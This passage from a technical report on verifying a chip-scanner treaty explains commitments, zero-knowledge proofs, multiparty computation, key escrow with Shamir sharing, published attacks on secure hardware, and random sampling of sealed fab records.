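The random k masks r, so the inspectorate learns nothing about r from s. A chipmaker that didn't know r could answer only if it had guessed the challenge beforehand. The chance of that is one in 11 here and negligible at full size. The chipmaker runs two proofs side by side, one for each possible digit, and may choose one of the two challenges itself, as long as they add up to the inspectorate's number. It can therefore fake one of the proofs but not both, and the inspectorate can't tell which is genuine. In practice a hash function supplies the challenge, so the two sides don't need to be online together.

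Proving that the total is under a cap takes one more step. The inspectorate divides g^cap by the product of all the commitments, which gives a commitment to the unused part of the cap. The chipmaker then proves that the unused part is not negative, without opening the total.

### Electricity bills without the readings

Most of the work on adding up sealed readings comes from electricity metering. A smart meter that records consumption every 15 or 30 minutes lets the supplier charge more at busy hours, but the readings also show when people get up and go on holiday. Privacy objections blocked compulsory smart meters in the Netherlands. In 2010 two research teams showed that the supplier could get a correct bill without seeing the readings.

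Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum (2010), in *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing*, put a small device between the meter and the supplier. The meter makes a Pedersen commitment to each reading v and signs the commitments. The device keeps the readings at home and works out the bill by multiplying each reading by the price t for its time slot. It sends the supplier the bill, the signed commitments and one combined blinding value. The supplier raises each commitment to the power of its price and multiplies the results:

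C1^t1 × C2^t2 × … = g^bill · h^r′

where r′ is the sum of the blinding values, each multiplied by its price. On an ordinary 2010 laptop processor, Jawurek and colleagues estimated, a supplier could check about 25,000 of these bills a day, each covering one household for one day.

A scanner treaty could give some passes more weight than others. If the parties agreed that one EUV pass counts as much as three DUV passes, the inspectorate would apply that weight by cubing the commitments from EUV scanners and leaving the others unchanged. The weight has to depend on something public, such as the scanner's type.

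Rial and Danezis (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, built a fast version for public prices and a general one for tariffs in which the price would reveal something, for instance by rising with consumption. In the general version, the supplier signs every line of its price list, and the customer proves that each hidden reading has a matching signed line. They measured both versions on one core of a server processor. The last two rows apply the speeds measured at the larger key size, 2,048 bits, to the example fab's 960,000 lot records.

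| | Fast version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Readings proved per second | 242,681 | 24 |
| Readings verified per second | 28,409 | 11 |
| Data sent for 1,000 readings | about 250 KB | about 10.6 MB |
| Proving the fab's year | 4 seconds | 11 hours |
| Verifying the fab's year | 34 seconds | 24 hours |

The general version proves a signature, a multiplication and a range for every reading, while the fast version needs no zero-knowledge proofs. A scanner total with range proofs would fall between them in computing time. Even the times in the slow column are practical, since they add up to a day of computing a year on hardware that is now 16 years old.

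The fast version can leave out range proofs only because a tamper-evident meter makes the commitments, and such a meter should not record a false value like minus a million. Sultan (2018), in *A Comprehensive Review on Privacy-Preserving Metering in Smart Grid*, compares 17 schemes and notes that all of them also rely on a trusted or tamper-proof meter. If the fab's own software makes the commitments, the inspectorate has to demand range proofs.

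Rial and Danezis also worried about missing readings, since a customer could lower the bill by leaving some out. Their meter gives each reading a number, and it also signs the final count if the supplier doesn't know how many readings to expect. Scanner records would already carry running numbers, but the scanner would also have to sign a final count.

Another weakness in Rial and Danezis's design matters more for chipmakers, because a supplier that provides the meter could choose the starting value of its random number generator, predict every blinding value and read all the commitments. Rial and Danezis also offer a slower version in which the meter signs the plain readings. The customer then makes new commitments with its own random numbers and proves that each one contains a signed reading. If ASML or an inspectorate supplied the counter on a scanner, the chipmaker should insist on the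 slower version.

The meter has little computing to do. In slides for OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014), Danezis reported that even 8-bit microcontrollers, among the simplest processors on sale, could do it in time. According to Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for meter makers, signing once a day increases the data a meter sends by two thirds, while signing once a month adds about 2%. A scanner already produces so much data that it could sign every lot.

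Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss later extended the design to customers with several meters, which is closer to a fab with 20 scanners.

### Rules that addition can't check

Pedersen commitments work well for proving sums, but a treaty also needs proof that no scanner printed two lots at once and that every record comes from a declared machine. A general zero-knowledge proof system can prove compliance with any rule that a computer program can check.

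The designer first turns the program into a long list of small equations called constraints, each containing at most one multiplication of hidden values. The constraint b × (1 − b) = 0, for example, forces b to be 0 or 1. The chipmaker fills in all the hidden values and uses the proof system to produce a short proof that every equation holds. For scanner logs, the rules might look like this:

| Rule | What the proof has to establish |
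|---|---|
| The total is under the cap | The cap minus the sum of the counts is not negative |
| Times are in order | Each start time minus the same scanner's previous finish time is not negative |
| Only declared scanners | Each serial number leads by hashing to the root of the declared list |
| No missing records | Each record number is one higher than the last |
| The records are the sealed ones | The fields hash to the daily code that the inspectorate already holds |

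The last rule ties the proof to the sealed log. Without it, the chipmaker could invent compliant records and base the proof on those. This rule also requires by far the most constraints. Following one record through a hash tree with SHA-256 takes about 826,000, while a range check on a wafer count takes a dozen or so.

Perry and Zhukov built such a proof for their warhead tracking system. It shows that a new entry in a warhead's record obeys the treaty's rules, for example that nobody has moved the warhead to an illegal location. Their program compiles to about 23 million constraints. On a rented cloud computer with 64 GB of memory, filling in the hidden values took 4 minutes 25 seconds on average, and producing the proof took another 32 minutes 50 seconds. The proof is 384 bytes long, and the other country can check it in 23 milliseconds.

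Proofs that are slow to make but quick to check suit a treaty, because the party with the secrets does most of the computing and every other state can easily check the result. Proving each lot record separately would still take a lot of computing. At 37.25 minutes each, the example fab's 960,000 proofs a year would keep about 68 such computers running nonstop. If each machine costs a dollar an hour, which is a rough guess, that comes to about $600,000 a year. A fab with 20 EUV scanners could afford this but would prefer to avoid the expense.

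### Batches and cheaper hash functions

The chipmaker can save most of that by proving a whole day's log at once, if it also changes the hash function. SHA-256 mixes individual bits, which is quick on a normal processor but takes a huge number of constraints in a proof. With Poseidon, one of the hash functions designed for use inside proofs, following a record through a tree takes about 4,050 constraints, roughly 200 times fewer than with SHA-256.

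The hashing for 5,760 places a day would take about 23 million constraints with Poseidon, almost exactly the size of the warhead proof. One machine could prove the day's log in about 37 minutes. With SHA-256, the same day's hashing would take 4.8 billion constraints, or more than five days of computing for each day of records. These estimates count only the hashing, and they overstate it because neighbouring records share most of their path to the root.

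Perry and Zhukov recommend a hash function like Poseidon for future versions. But Poseidon is much younger than SHA-256, and neither the United States nor China has adopted it as a standard. A chipmaker could put two roots in each daily code, one made with the national standards and one with Poseidon, and prove its totals from the Poseidon tree. Inspectors would check any record they opened against both roots, so a chipmaker that sealed a different log in each tree would risk discovery each time they opened one.

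Each daily proof could keep the day's total secret by producing a Pedersen commitment to it. The inspectorate could then multiply the daily commitments to get a commitment to the quarter's total. The general proof would enforce the complicated rules but wouldn't have to add up the daily totals.

### Proving speeds in 2025 and 2026

The warhead figures already look dated, largely because of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Its developers want computers to check a short proof of each new block of transactions instead of repeating all the work. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025) reported for the Ethereum Foundation that the time to prove a block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost had fallen 45-fold. By December 2025 such systems could prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the target hardware, which Ethproofs (2025), a site that tracks these proofs, defines as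 equipment costing at most $100,000 and drawing at most 10 kilowatts. Ethproofs recorded smaller gains over its first nine months, fivefold in time and fifteenfold in cost, so the size of the improvement depends on the starting point.

The amount of hardware needed has fallen since then. In October 2026 the blockchain project ZKsync said that a single graphics processor had proved 7,200 blocks in a row, 99% of them in under 10 seconds each, according to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026).

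Many of these systems are virtual machines that can prove an ordinary program ran correctly, so nobody has to write constraints by hand. The investment firm a16z crypto reports in *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* that its system, Lattice Jolt, proves over 10 million processor steps a second on a MacBook, with proofs under 100 KB. The example fab's full daily tree, with 8,192 places of 16 fields each, takes about 262,000 hashes. If each hash needs 10,000 steps, another round guess, the laptop could prove the whole day's log with SHA-256 in under five minutes. Adding a second national hash function would roughly double that time. If these speeds hold up, the chipmaker could keep the hash functions that governments already trust and would have little need for Poseidon.

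Producing a separate proof for each lot record has also become plausible. Microsoft Research's *Vega*, announced in May 2026, lets people prove a fact about a digital identity document without showing the document. A phone produces the proof in 92 milliseconds, or 62 for smaller documents. At 62 milliseconds each, proofs for an average day's 2,630 lot records would take less than three minutes. The real time would be longer, because *Vega* is fast partly because the phone does some work once per document and reuses it in later proofs, while a fab would prove each lot record only once. Each proof for a small document is also 83 KB, so a year of lot-record proofs that size would fill about 80 GB, compared with 0.4 GB for 384-byte proofs.

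Proofs designed for one kind of calculation can take even less computing. Lattice Jolt needs roughly 10,000 times as much computing as running the program. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for a system that proves which AI model produced an answer. The overhead for a scanner log would be higher, because AI models consist mostly of multiplication and addition, which suit proofs far better than hashing does. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A treaty on chips and models might then use related tools for both.

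Ethereum's blocks are public, so its developers mainly want proofs that are short and quick to check. The proof systems that set speed records there might not hide their inputs, so a chipmaker would have to confirm that the version it used keeps its data hidden.

### How a proof system can fail

A flaw in a proof system is worse than a stolen key for one scanner, because it could let someone forge a proof of any total. Designers measure the difficulty of forgery in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work required. Many fast systems have relied on unproven conjectures for part of their security, and in 2025 researchers disproved some of those conjectures. Kadianakis warned that a system advertised at 100 bits might have only 80, which would make forgery about a million times easier.

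The Ethereum Foundation has since set deadlines of May 2026 for 100 bits of provable security and December 2026 for 128 bits (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026, *zkEVM Security Sprint*). A treaty meant to last for decades should require 128 bits and accept slower proofs.

Some proof systems also need a trusted setup. Before anyone can use them, somebody has to generate secret random numbers, derive public ones from them and destroy the secrets. Anyone who kept the secrets could forge proofs without being detected. These systems generally produce the shortest proofs. States can share the setup so that forgery is possible only if every participant cheats, and rival governments are well suited to this because they are unlikely to collude. But a state that joined the treaty later would have to trust the original group. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) ruled out trusted setups for the last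 step that compresses a proof, and accepted proofs of up to 300 KB instead. An inspectorate that receives one proof a day could easily handle proofs of that size.

### A total across rival firms

If a national cap covers several chipmakers, they can use secure multiparty computation to calculate their combined total without showing their individual figures to one another or to a central collector.

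The three firms in the earlier example had 60, 30 and 10 million passes. Each firm splits its figure, in millions, into three random-looking shares that add up to it modulo 1,000, and sends one share to each of three servers.

| Millions of passes | Server A | Server B | Server C | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 417 | 250 | 393 | 60 |
| Firm 2 | 805 | 112 | 113 | 30 |
| Firm 3 | 291 | 640 | 79 | 10 |
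| Server's total | 513 | 2 | 585 | 100 |

Each server adds up the shares it received and publishes only that sum. The three sums add up to 1,100, which is 100 modulo 1,000. The shares Server A received, 417, 805 and 291, are random numbers, and even the shares from two servers wouldn't reveal any firm's figure. The shares from all three would, so the servers need operators who are unlikely to conspire.

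Westrich (2025) writes in *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* that the technique gives exact results without added noise but requires heavy computing and communication. Those demands hardly matter for a simple sum, but they would if the firms wanted to run a more complicated analysis on their joint data, such as a search for suspicious patterns.

In January 2008, Danish farmers used multiparty computation to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. Danisco was the only company in Denmark that bought the crop, and a farmer's bids would have shown it how profitably the farm could produce, which it could have used in later negotiations. So about 1,200 farmers split their bids into encrypted shares for three servers, run by Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers who had built the system. The servers calculated the market price without anyone seeing an individual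 bid, and the farmers traded contracts for about 25,000 tonnes of beet.

Chipmakers are in a similar position, with competitors and a powerful toolmaker watching. But a chipmaker would gain by entering a low figure, whereas a farmer who entered a false bid risked a bad deal. The sealed records already give each firm a Pedersen commitment to its total, and the inspectorate can multiply the firms' commitments just as it multiplies those for lots. The firms then use the servers to add up their totals and, separately, their blinding values. If any firm enters a false number, the result won't match the product of the commitments.

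The mismatch wouldn't show which firm had lied, so each firm would also commit to every share it sends. Each server could then check its shares against each firm's sealed total. Pedersen invented his commitments for this purpose.

### What a correct proof still leaks

Zero knowledge means that the inspectorate learns nothing beyond the result, but the result can be informative. If the chipmaker proves a declared total of 24 million passes, anyone who knows the number and speed of its scanners can still work out its utilization.

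Yes-or-no answers reveal less, unless an inspector can ask for many of them. The example fab could make at most 40.3 million passes a year. An inspector free to choose the caps might ask whether the total was under 20 million and, if not, whether it was under 30 million, and keep halving the range. Ten answers would narrow the total to a range of about 40,000 passes. The treaty should therefore set the caps before the period begins and allow no others for the same records.

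The rules that a proof checks can also reveal trade secrets. For example, the proof may have to show that no lot ran faster than is physically possible, to catch invented records. The inspectorate learns nothing new if it takes the speed limit from ASML's specifications, but if the chipmaker asks for a higher limit because its dose is unusually low, the request reveals the low dose.

Even the length of a calculation may reveal how busy a scanner was. Rial and Danezis proved that the supplier in their scheme learns only the bill and the number of readings, but for a scanner the number of readings is roughly the number of lots. A virtual machine also runs more steps on a busy day, and its proof may show how many. To prevent this, the program should go through all 5,760 places every day, including the empty ones.

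If a country has only two chipmakers, a proof about their combined total reveals information about each firm to the other. Suppose they share a national cap of 50 million passes and jointly prove that they stayed within it. A firm that made 30 million now knows that its rival made at most 20 million, and no improvement in the proof can prevent that.

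## Holding the detailed records in joint escrow

An inspector can't use a sealed record if the chipmaker refuses to open it or says it has lost the salt. If the treaty counted every such case as a violation, a fire or a broken disk might force governments to decide whether to leave the treaty.

Joint escrow provides another way to reach the records. The chipmaker deposits an encrypted copy, which an agreed number of separate key holders can open together without the chipmaker's help. In the nuclear scheme of Philippe and colleagues, by contrast, only the declaring state can open its list. Escrow also benefits an honest chipmaker, because if a fire destroyed its own records, it could still use the escrowed copy to show that it had nothing to hide.

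The copy would be small. With 16 fields per record, the example fab's salts would take up about 250 MB a year, and the values perhaps the same amount. No fab is known to keep its records this way.

### Splitting a key

The chipmaker encrypts each day's records from each scanner with a new key, then splits that key into five shares, any three of which restore it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this way of splitting a key in 1979. Each share is a point on a parabola that encodes the key, and at least three points are needed to determine the parabola.

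Suppose the key is 8 and all arithmetic is modulo 23. The chipmaker picks two random numbers, 3 and 2, and uses them to build a formula:

f(x) = 8 + 3x + 2x²

The first holder receives f(1) = 13. The others receive f(2) = 22, f(3) = 12, f(4) = 6 and f(5) = 4. The key is f(0), which nobody receives. If the first three holders cooperate, they calculate

3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 39 − 66 + 12 = −15

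and −15 is 8 modulo 23. Holders 2, 3 and 4 use different multipliers and get the same key: 6 × 22 − 8 × 12 + 3 × 6 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 8.

Two holders learn nothing about the key. Holders 1 and 2 know that the key equals the third share minus 27, but that share could be any number from 0 to 22. Each possibility gives a different key, so more computing power wouldn't help them.

A real key has 256 bits, so each share takes 32 bytes. The example fab would create one key per scanner per day, or 7,300 a year, and each holder would store about 234 KB of shares for that year. Separate keys let the holders open scanner 7's records for one Tuesday and leave everything else sealed.

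The chipmaker could sabotage the escrow by handing out shares that don't fit together or by encrypting nonsense. Pedersen commitments to the numbers in the formula let each holder check its own share. To check the contents, the holders could decrypt the records for a few randomly chosen days on a guarded machine that reports only whether they match the daily code. If the records for 5% of days were nonsense, testing 20 days would expose the fraud about 64% of the time. The chipmaker could instead extend its daily zero-knowledge proof to cover the encrypted file, so that every day's records are checked.

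### Choosing the five holders

The chipmaker doesn't need a share. If it is willing to open its records and still has them, nobody needs the escrow. ASML shouldn't have one either, because it would gain from seeing its customers' settings. One workable set of holders is:

| Key holder | Reason to include it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Government of the fab's country | Will protect the chipmaker's secrets | Refuses in order to hide a violation |
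| A rival government | Will want suspicions followed up | Passes records to its own chipmakers |
| The inspectorate | Knows the evidence | Has staff from many countries who could leak |
| A neutral government | Has no advanced chip industry to help | Gives in to pressure from a larger state |
| An audit firm the chipmaker picks | Would lose clients if it leaked | Depends on the chipmaker for fees |

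The number of shares needed to open the records affects two risks in opposite directions. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief or a bribe within a year, and a 10% chance of refusing or being unable to help when asked. Both figures are guesses. If the holders' failures are independent, the chance that three or more of the five lose their shares is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

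The records become unavailable if three or more holders refuse. The same formula, with 0.1 and 0.9, gives a probability of about 0.9% for this. Other arrangements compare as follows.

| Shares needed | Thieves could read the records | Records unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |
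| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.3% |

Negotiators who worry mainly about leaks will want to require every share of the key, but then one lost share makes the records unreadable. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body of cryptographers, required every share in its 2025 election, as the security expert Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Three trustees each held a share so that no two could read the votes. One trustee lost his, and the association had to annul the election. Heise online's *WTF* comments that the association seems to have regarded collusion as a much greater risk than locking itself out. The association has since decided to require two shares out of three, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

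In a treaty, a holder might also deliberately "lose" its key. Harack and colleagues discuss shared keys for licensing AI hardware and point out that when every holder must agree, each one has a veto.

The figures in the table understate the risks if some holders are allies, as the audit firm and the government of the fab's country might be. If these two always act together, and thieves who reach one also reach the other, the risk of theft in the three-of-five arrangement rises from 0.12% to 0.7%, and the risk of unavailability from 0.9% to 2.8%. If three holders are allied in this way, the risks are 5% and 10%, the same as for a single holder.

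Holders are especially likely to refuse in groups, because an accusation serious enough to need the escrow will probably divide governments along existing alliances. The number of shares each alliance holds therefore matters more than the 10% guess. In a three-of-five arrangement, no alliance should hold more than two shares, because three allied holders could read the records on their own or block everyone else from reading them. A four-of-seven arrangement would allow up to three per alliance, which may suit a treaty with many members.

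Holders who aren't allies can also fail together if they all keep their shares in the same model of device or with the same cloud company, so the treaty should require them to use different models and companies.

### Where to keep the encrypted copy

Three holders who conspire still need the encrypted records, so where the records are stored adds a second layer of protection. The chipmaker would prefer its own fab, but a fire there, accidental or deliberate, could destroy both the copy and the original.

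Storing the records in a neutral country makes them safer from the chipmaker but not from the host country. Harack and colleagues compare such a site to an embassy, which the host state can always seize by force. The host can also control which people and equipment enter and monitor signals that leave the building.

Harack and colleagues' preferred solution is a data centre run by a neutral government or international body. The inspected state and its rivals would both check the hardware and guard the building, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both sides. Harack and colleagues designed the centre to check AI computations. They say some of its security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and they regard its feasibility as a major open question for AI verification.

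A scanner escrow would be much easier, because half a gigabyte of records a year fits on one ordinary server. Each side would need to inspect that server and the locked room holding it, instead of thousands of AI chips.

Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device in the data centre, in case someone attacks it. Copying this for scanner records would be a mistake, because a government whose chipmaker was under suspicion could then legally destroy the evidence. The treaty could avoid this by storing the encrypted copies in two or three countries and using the jointly guarded room only to decrypt them. Either side could still wipe the machine in that room, but this would destroy only the decrypted data, and the holders could start again from another copy.

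### Reading the records or asking a question

Once three holders agree, they could decrypt the records and let inspectors read them. Inspectors could then notice patterns that nobody had thought to ask about. But they would also see everything in the file, and Harack and colleagues observe that a person's memory can't be wiped the way a computer's can.

The alternative is to run an agreed query and reveal only the answer, such as whether scanner 7 made more than 100 passes in a given week. A cooperating chipmaker could answer with a zero-knowledge proof, but the escrow exists for cases in which the chipmaker isn't cooperating. Someone else therefore has to process the decrypted records without seeing them.

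Secure hardware is meant to allow this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes one widely used version. The processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that the server's operator never has. It also signs an attestation, a report that identifies the program it is running. The attestation doesn't show that the program is sound, so both sides would have to read the code of every query before it runs.

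Asad and colleagues also note that users still have to trust AMD, which designed the chip and controls the keys behind its signatures, and trust whoever physically holds the machine not to tamper with it. Researchers have recently exploited weaknesses in both areas.

**Attacks by the server's operator.** The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two attacks on AMD's hardware that became public in November. *Mior* (2026) describes the first, in which the operator interferes while the server starts up. The chip's security processor tries to write a table of memory protections, but the operator diverts the writes to another device, such as a graphics card, so part of the real table stays blank. The researchers could then read and change a protected program's memory, and they succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They could also make a malicious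 program's attestation describe a harmless one. In the second attack, *SKYFALL*, the operator makes a protected program fail to start and reads data left in the processor's cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way. AMD has issued fixes for both, although it planned to give server makers the last part of the Mior fix only in December.

**Attacks with physical access.** In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a $159 device that sits between a server and its memory and drops selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. They used it to read protected memory and forge attestations on TDX, Intel's version of secure hardware. An attacker needs only one brief visit to install the device. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation signing keys from fully updated Intel machines, using equipment that cost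 under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for a secure one. Intel told them it couldn't fix the underlying encryption on current chips with an update.

**Attacks on attestation.** *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's first generation of these chips, using software alone. Even a genuine attestation may come from a machine other than the intended one. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine.

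Most of these attacks require control of the server's software or a few minutes alone with the machine. A cloud company has both, and so would a chipmaker or rival government that hosted the escrow computer. The chipmaker would tamper with the machine to forge an answer, since it already knows its own records, and the rival would do so to steal data. Keeping the computer in a jointly guarded room should prevent both.

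Secure hardware is therefore useful as a second barrier behind the guards, but not as a replacement for them. The treaty's parties can also take precautions that would be impractical for a cloud company with thousands of servers. They can name the individual processors allowed to run queries, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. They can also keep the machine off every network and have couriers bring the encrypted files and the key shares separately, which leaves no network connection to divert. Running each query on both an AMD and an Intel machine would expose a forged answer unless someone had broken into both, though it would also give a thief two targets.

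The hardware will also change during the treaty's life, so the technical annex will need a procedure for approving replacements. For example, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel is retiring SGX, its older secure hardware, in favour of TDX.

Even with perfect hardware, the answers to an inspector's queries could reveal trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that compliance tests return only yes or no where possible. This protects a large AI model well, because each answer reveals at most one bit of a model that takes up gigabytes or more. But an inspector could find one of 401 possible doses in nine answers by repeatedly asking whether the dose is above a cap and halving the remaining range each time. The treaty should therefore specify which fields a query may use and limit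 the number of queries about the same records.

### An opening from start to finish

Opening the escrow should be a late step in any dispute. Baker and colleagues set out a sequence for ambiguous findings in which the inspecting side first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious site more closely, and only then turns to more intrusive methods, which would include opening the escrow.

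Suppose the inspectorate suspects that scanner 7 was printing during a week of declared maintenance in March. The procedure could run as follows, with time limits that are only suggestions:

1. The inspectorate asks the chipmaker to open the scanner's records for that week. If the chipmaker hasn't done so after 14 days, for whatever reason, the inspectorate may turn to the escrow.
2. It sends the five holders a request that names the scanner, the seven days and the question: did the scanner make more than 100 passes? It attaches the program that will answer it, which uses only serial numbers and wafer counts.
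3. The chipmaker's government and the state that raised the suspicion both review the program. The holders then have ten days to vote, and any that refuse must give written reasons.
4. If at least three agree, they send their shares of the seven keys to the guarded room. The chipmaker, the inspectorate and the suspicious state all watch the machine run.
5. The machine first checks the decrypted records against the seven daily codes. It then displays "yes", "no" or "records don't match".
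6. Technicians destroy the machine's memory and drives the same day, in front of the same observers. The inspectorate keeps the program and the answer.

A "yes" might justify a second query for the exact number of passes. If the records didn't match, the chipmaker would have deposited a false copy, which the treaty should treat as a violation in itself.

Some disputes will need human judgement, for example when a software crash leaves a scanner's records in disorder. Harack and colleagues suggest that an assessor could examine the data inside the guarded site and send out a single yes-or-no answer, perhaps with a flag that both sides can see from outside. The assessor might then be barred for some years from working for any government or leading AI company. For scanner records, the ban should cover chipmakers and toolmakers, and apply alongside the treaty's other penalties for leaks.

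The rules also have to cover a country that leaves the treaty. Its chipmakers will want the copies destroyed at once, while the remaining members will want to know what the country was doing before it left. One compromise would be to allow requests about past records for 90 days after a notice of withdrawal and then destroy the copies. Members would have to agree to this at the outset, because the departing country won't agree to it later.

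### Theft and later decryption

A chipmaker could object that the safest protection against theft is to have no second copy of the records. A thief could also keep the encrypted records until better computers or a flaw in the encryption made them readable. Several measures can reduce this risk, but each has a drawback.

The holders can reduce the risk of theft by deleting their shares early. If they kept the same shares for ten years, with the 5% yearly risk of theft used above, thieves would have a 32% chance of collecting three of them. Over 18 months, the chance is about 0.4%. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive AI data for perhaps only days if nothing looks wrong. That would be too short for scanner records, because evidence such as a supplier's invoices may take six months to appear. Eighteen months would leave time to investigate.

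Deletion works even if two of the five holders secretly keep their shares of a key, because those two can't restore it once the other three have destroyed theirs.

The holders can also renew their shares without changing the key. In the toy example, they add a second formula, 4x + x², which is zero at x = 0 and so leaves the key at 8. The five shares change from 13, 22, 12, 6 and 4 to 18, 11, 10, 15 and 3. A thief who stole the first two shares before the change and the third after it would get the wrong key, 39 − 66 + 10 = −17, or 6. In practice, each holder contributes its own random formula, so nobody knows the total change. If the holders renewed their shares every quarter, a thief would have to steal three shares within the same quarter, and the risk over 18 months would fall from 0.4% to about 0.01%.

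Neither measure helps if a thief has already copied the encrypted files and later breaks the encryption. The only protection then is to have stored less in the files. The hash tree makes this easy, because the escrow can hold the hash of the branch that contains dose, focus and corrections instead of the branch itself, and the machine can still rebuild the daily code. The escrow would need only about four fields per record, or some 125 MB a year for the example fab. Those fields would still show how many wafers a scanner printed in its busiest hours, which gives a rough idea of its average dose.

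Alternatively, the escrow could hold only a sample of the records. Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which the inspecting side picks the sample from a list of hashes, without seeing the underlying data. The chipmaker would first seal the day's log, and the inspectorate would then choose, say, 5% of the log's entries at random for deposit. A scanner running at full speed prints about 1,546 lots a week, so the escrow would hold records of about 77. That would be enough to show that the scanner had been heavily used, but the sample would miss a single hour's printing more often than not.

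The records are small enough that the holders could split them directly, as they would split a key, instead of encrypting them. A thief with one or two shares could then not recover the records, even with a future computer. Each holder would have to store a share as large as the records, but that is only 125 MB a year. Couriers would have to carry the shares, because anyone who recorded them on a network could wait for a way to break the encryption used there.

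## Checking sealed records against the fab

A zero-knowledge proof, like a commitment, can't show that the sealed records are true. If the example fab makes 24 million wafer passes but seals records of only 22 million, it can still prove that its records total 22 million, so inspectors have to compare the records with real wafers and machines.

The other two million passes could be missing for two reasons. The chipmaker may have sealed false records, for instance by entering 1 wafer for a lot of 25, or it may have printed whole lots and sealed no record of them. Inspectors can find false records by opening some at random and checking them. But they could open every sealed record without finding an unrecorded lot, so they need other evidence for those. The scheme also works only if nobody has tampered with the scanner's own log.

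### Opening records at random

Let f be the share of records that are false. One random opening hits an honest record with probability 1 − f, and n openings all hit honest records with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of hitting at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of records that are false | 300 openings | 3,000 openings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
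| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

The number of records inspectors must open hardly depends on the size of the log. If a fab had ten times as many lots, they would still need to open 300 records to catch falsification in 1% of the records.

A record that shows 1 wafer instead of 25 hides 24 passes. If 1% of the example fab's yearly records were false in this way, they would hide about 230,000 passes, enough for 11,500 finished wafers at 20 passes each. At 0.1%, they would hide enough for 1,150 wafers. A chipmaker that cheats at the lower rate has a good chance of escaping detection in one round of 300 openings. If inspectors open 300 records every quarter, they have a 70% chance of catching it within a year.

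A chipmaker that cheats does best to make large changes to a few records. If it instead lowered every wafer count by one, every record would be false, and the first careful check would expose the cheating.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, starts from the amount it wants to detect. Its safeguards glossary gives the sample size as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

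N is the number of items, D is the smallest number of false items that could hide the amount, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. Suppose a scanner inspectorate wants to detect 20,000 hidden passes, equivalent to 1,000 finished wafers, in a quarter with 240,000 lots. At 24 passes per false record, the chipmaker would have to falsify at least 834 records. The IAEA commonly works with detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. To reach them here, the inspectorate would have to open 65, 200 and 662 records, respectively.

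These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every false record they open. If they recognised only half, opening 300 records would give them a 78% chance of detecting falsification in 1% of records, instead of 95%.

The best way to check a record is to compare it with the wafers themselves. Because chips take months to make, most of the wafers a scanner printed last week are still in the building. An inspector can ask for a record's lot number and wafer count, find the box that holds the lot, and count the wafers. If the fab has since split the lot or scrapped some of its wafers, the inspector can compare the record with the count from the machine that coated the wafers with resist.

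Few fields are necessary for this:

| Field | Use to the inspector | What opening it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Lot number | Finding the wafers | The customer, to anyone who also has the order book |
| Wafer count | Comparing with the wafers | The size of one batch |
| Scanner and start time | Comparing with maintenance reports | When that scanner was busy |
| Finish time | None in a routine check | The dose, when combined with the start time and wafer count |
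| Dose, focus, corrections, recipe | None | The process itself |

If the log has a fixed place for each scanner and five-minute interval, a record's position already gives the scanner and the approximate start time. Inspectors should open places scattered across the log, because opening consecutive places for one scanner would reveal its speed and roughly its dose.

Even when inspectors open only scattered places, they can estimate the fab's utilization from the share that are empty. The example fab fills about 46% of its 5,760 daily places, so inspectors who choose places at random would have to open about 657 to find 300 lots. That would be enough to estimate utilization to within about five percentage points. A chipmaker that has declared its total loses nothing by this, but one that has proved only that it is under a cap might reasonably object.

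### The mailbox at a nuclear fuel plant

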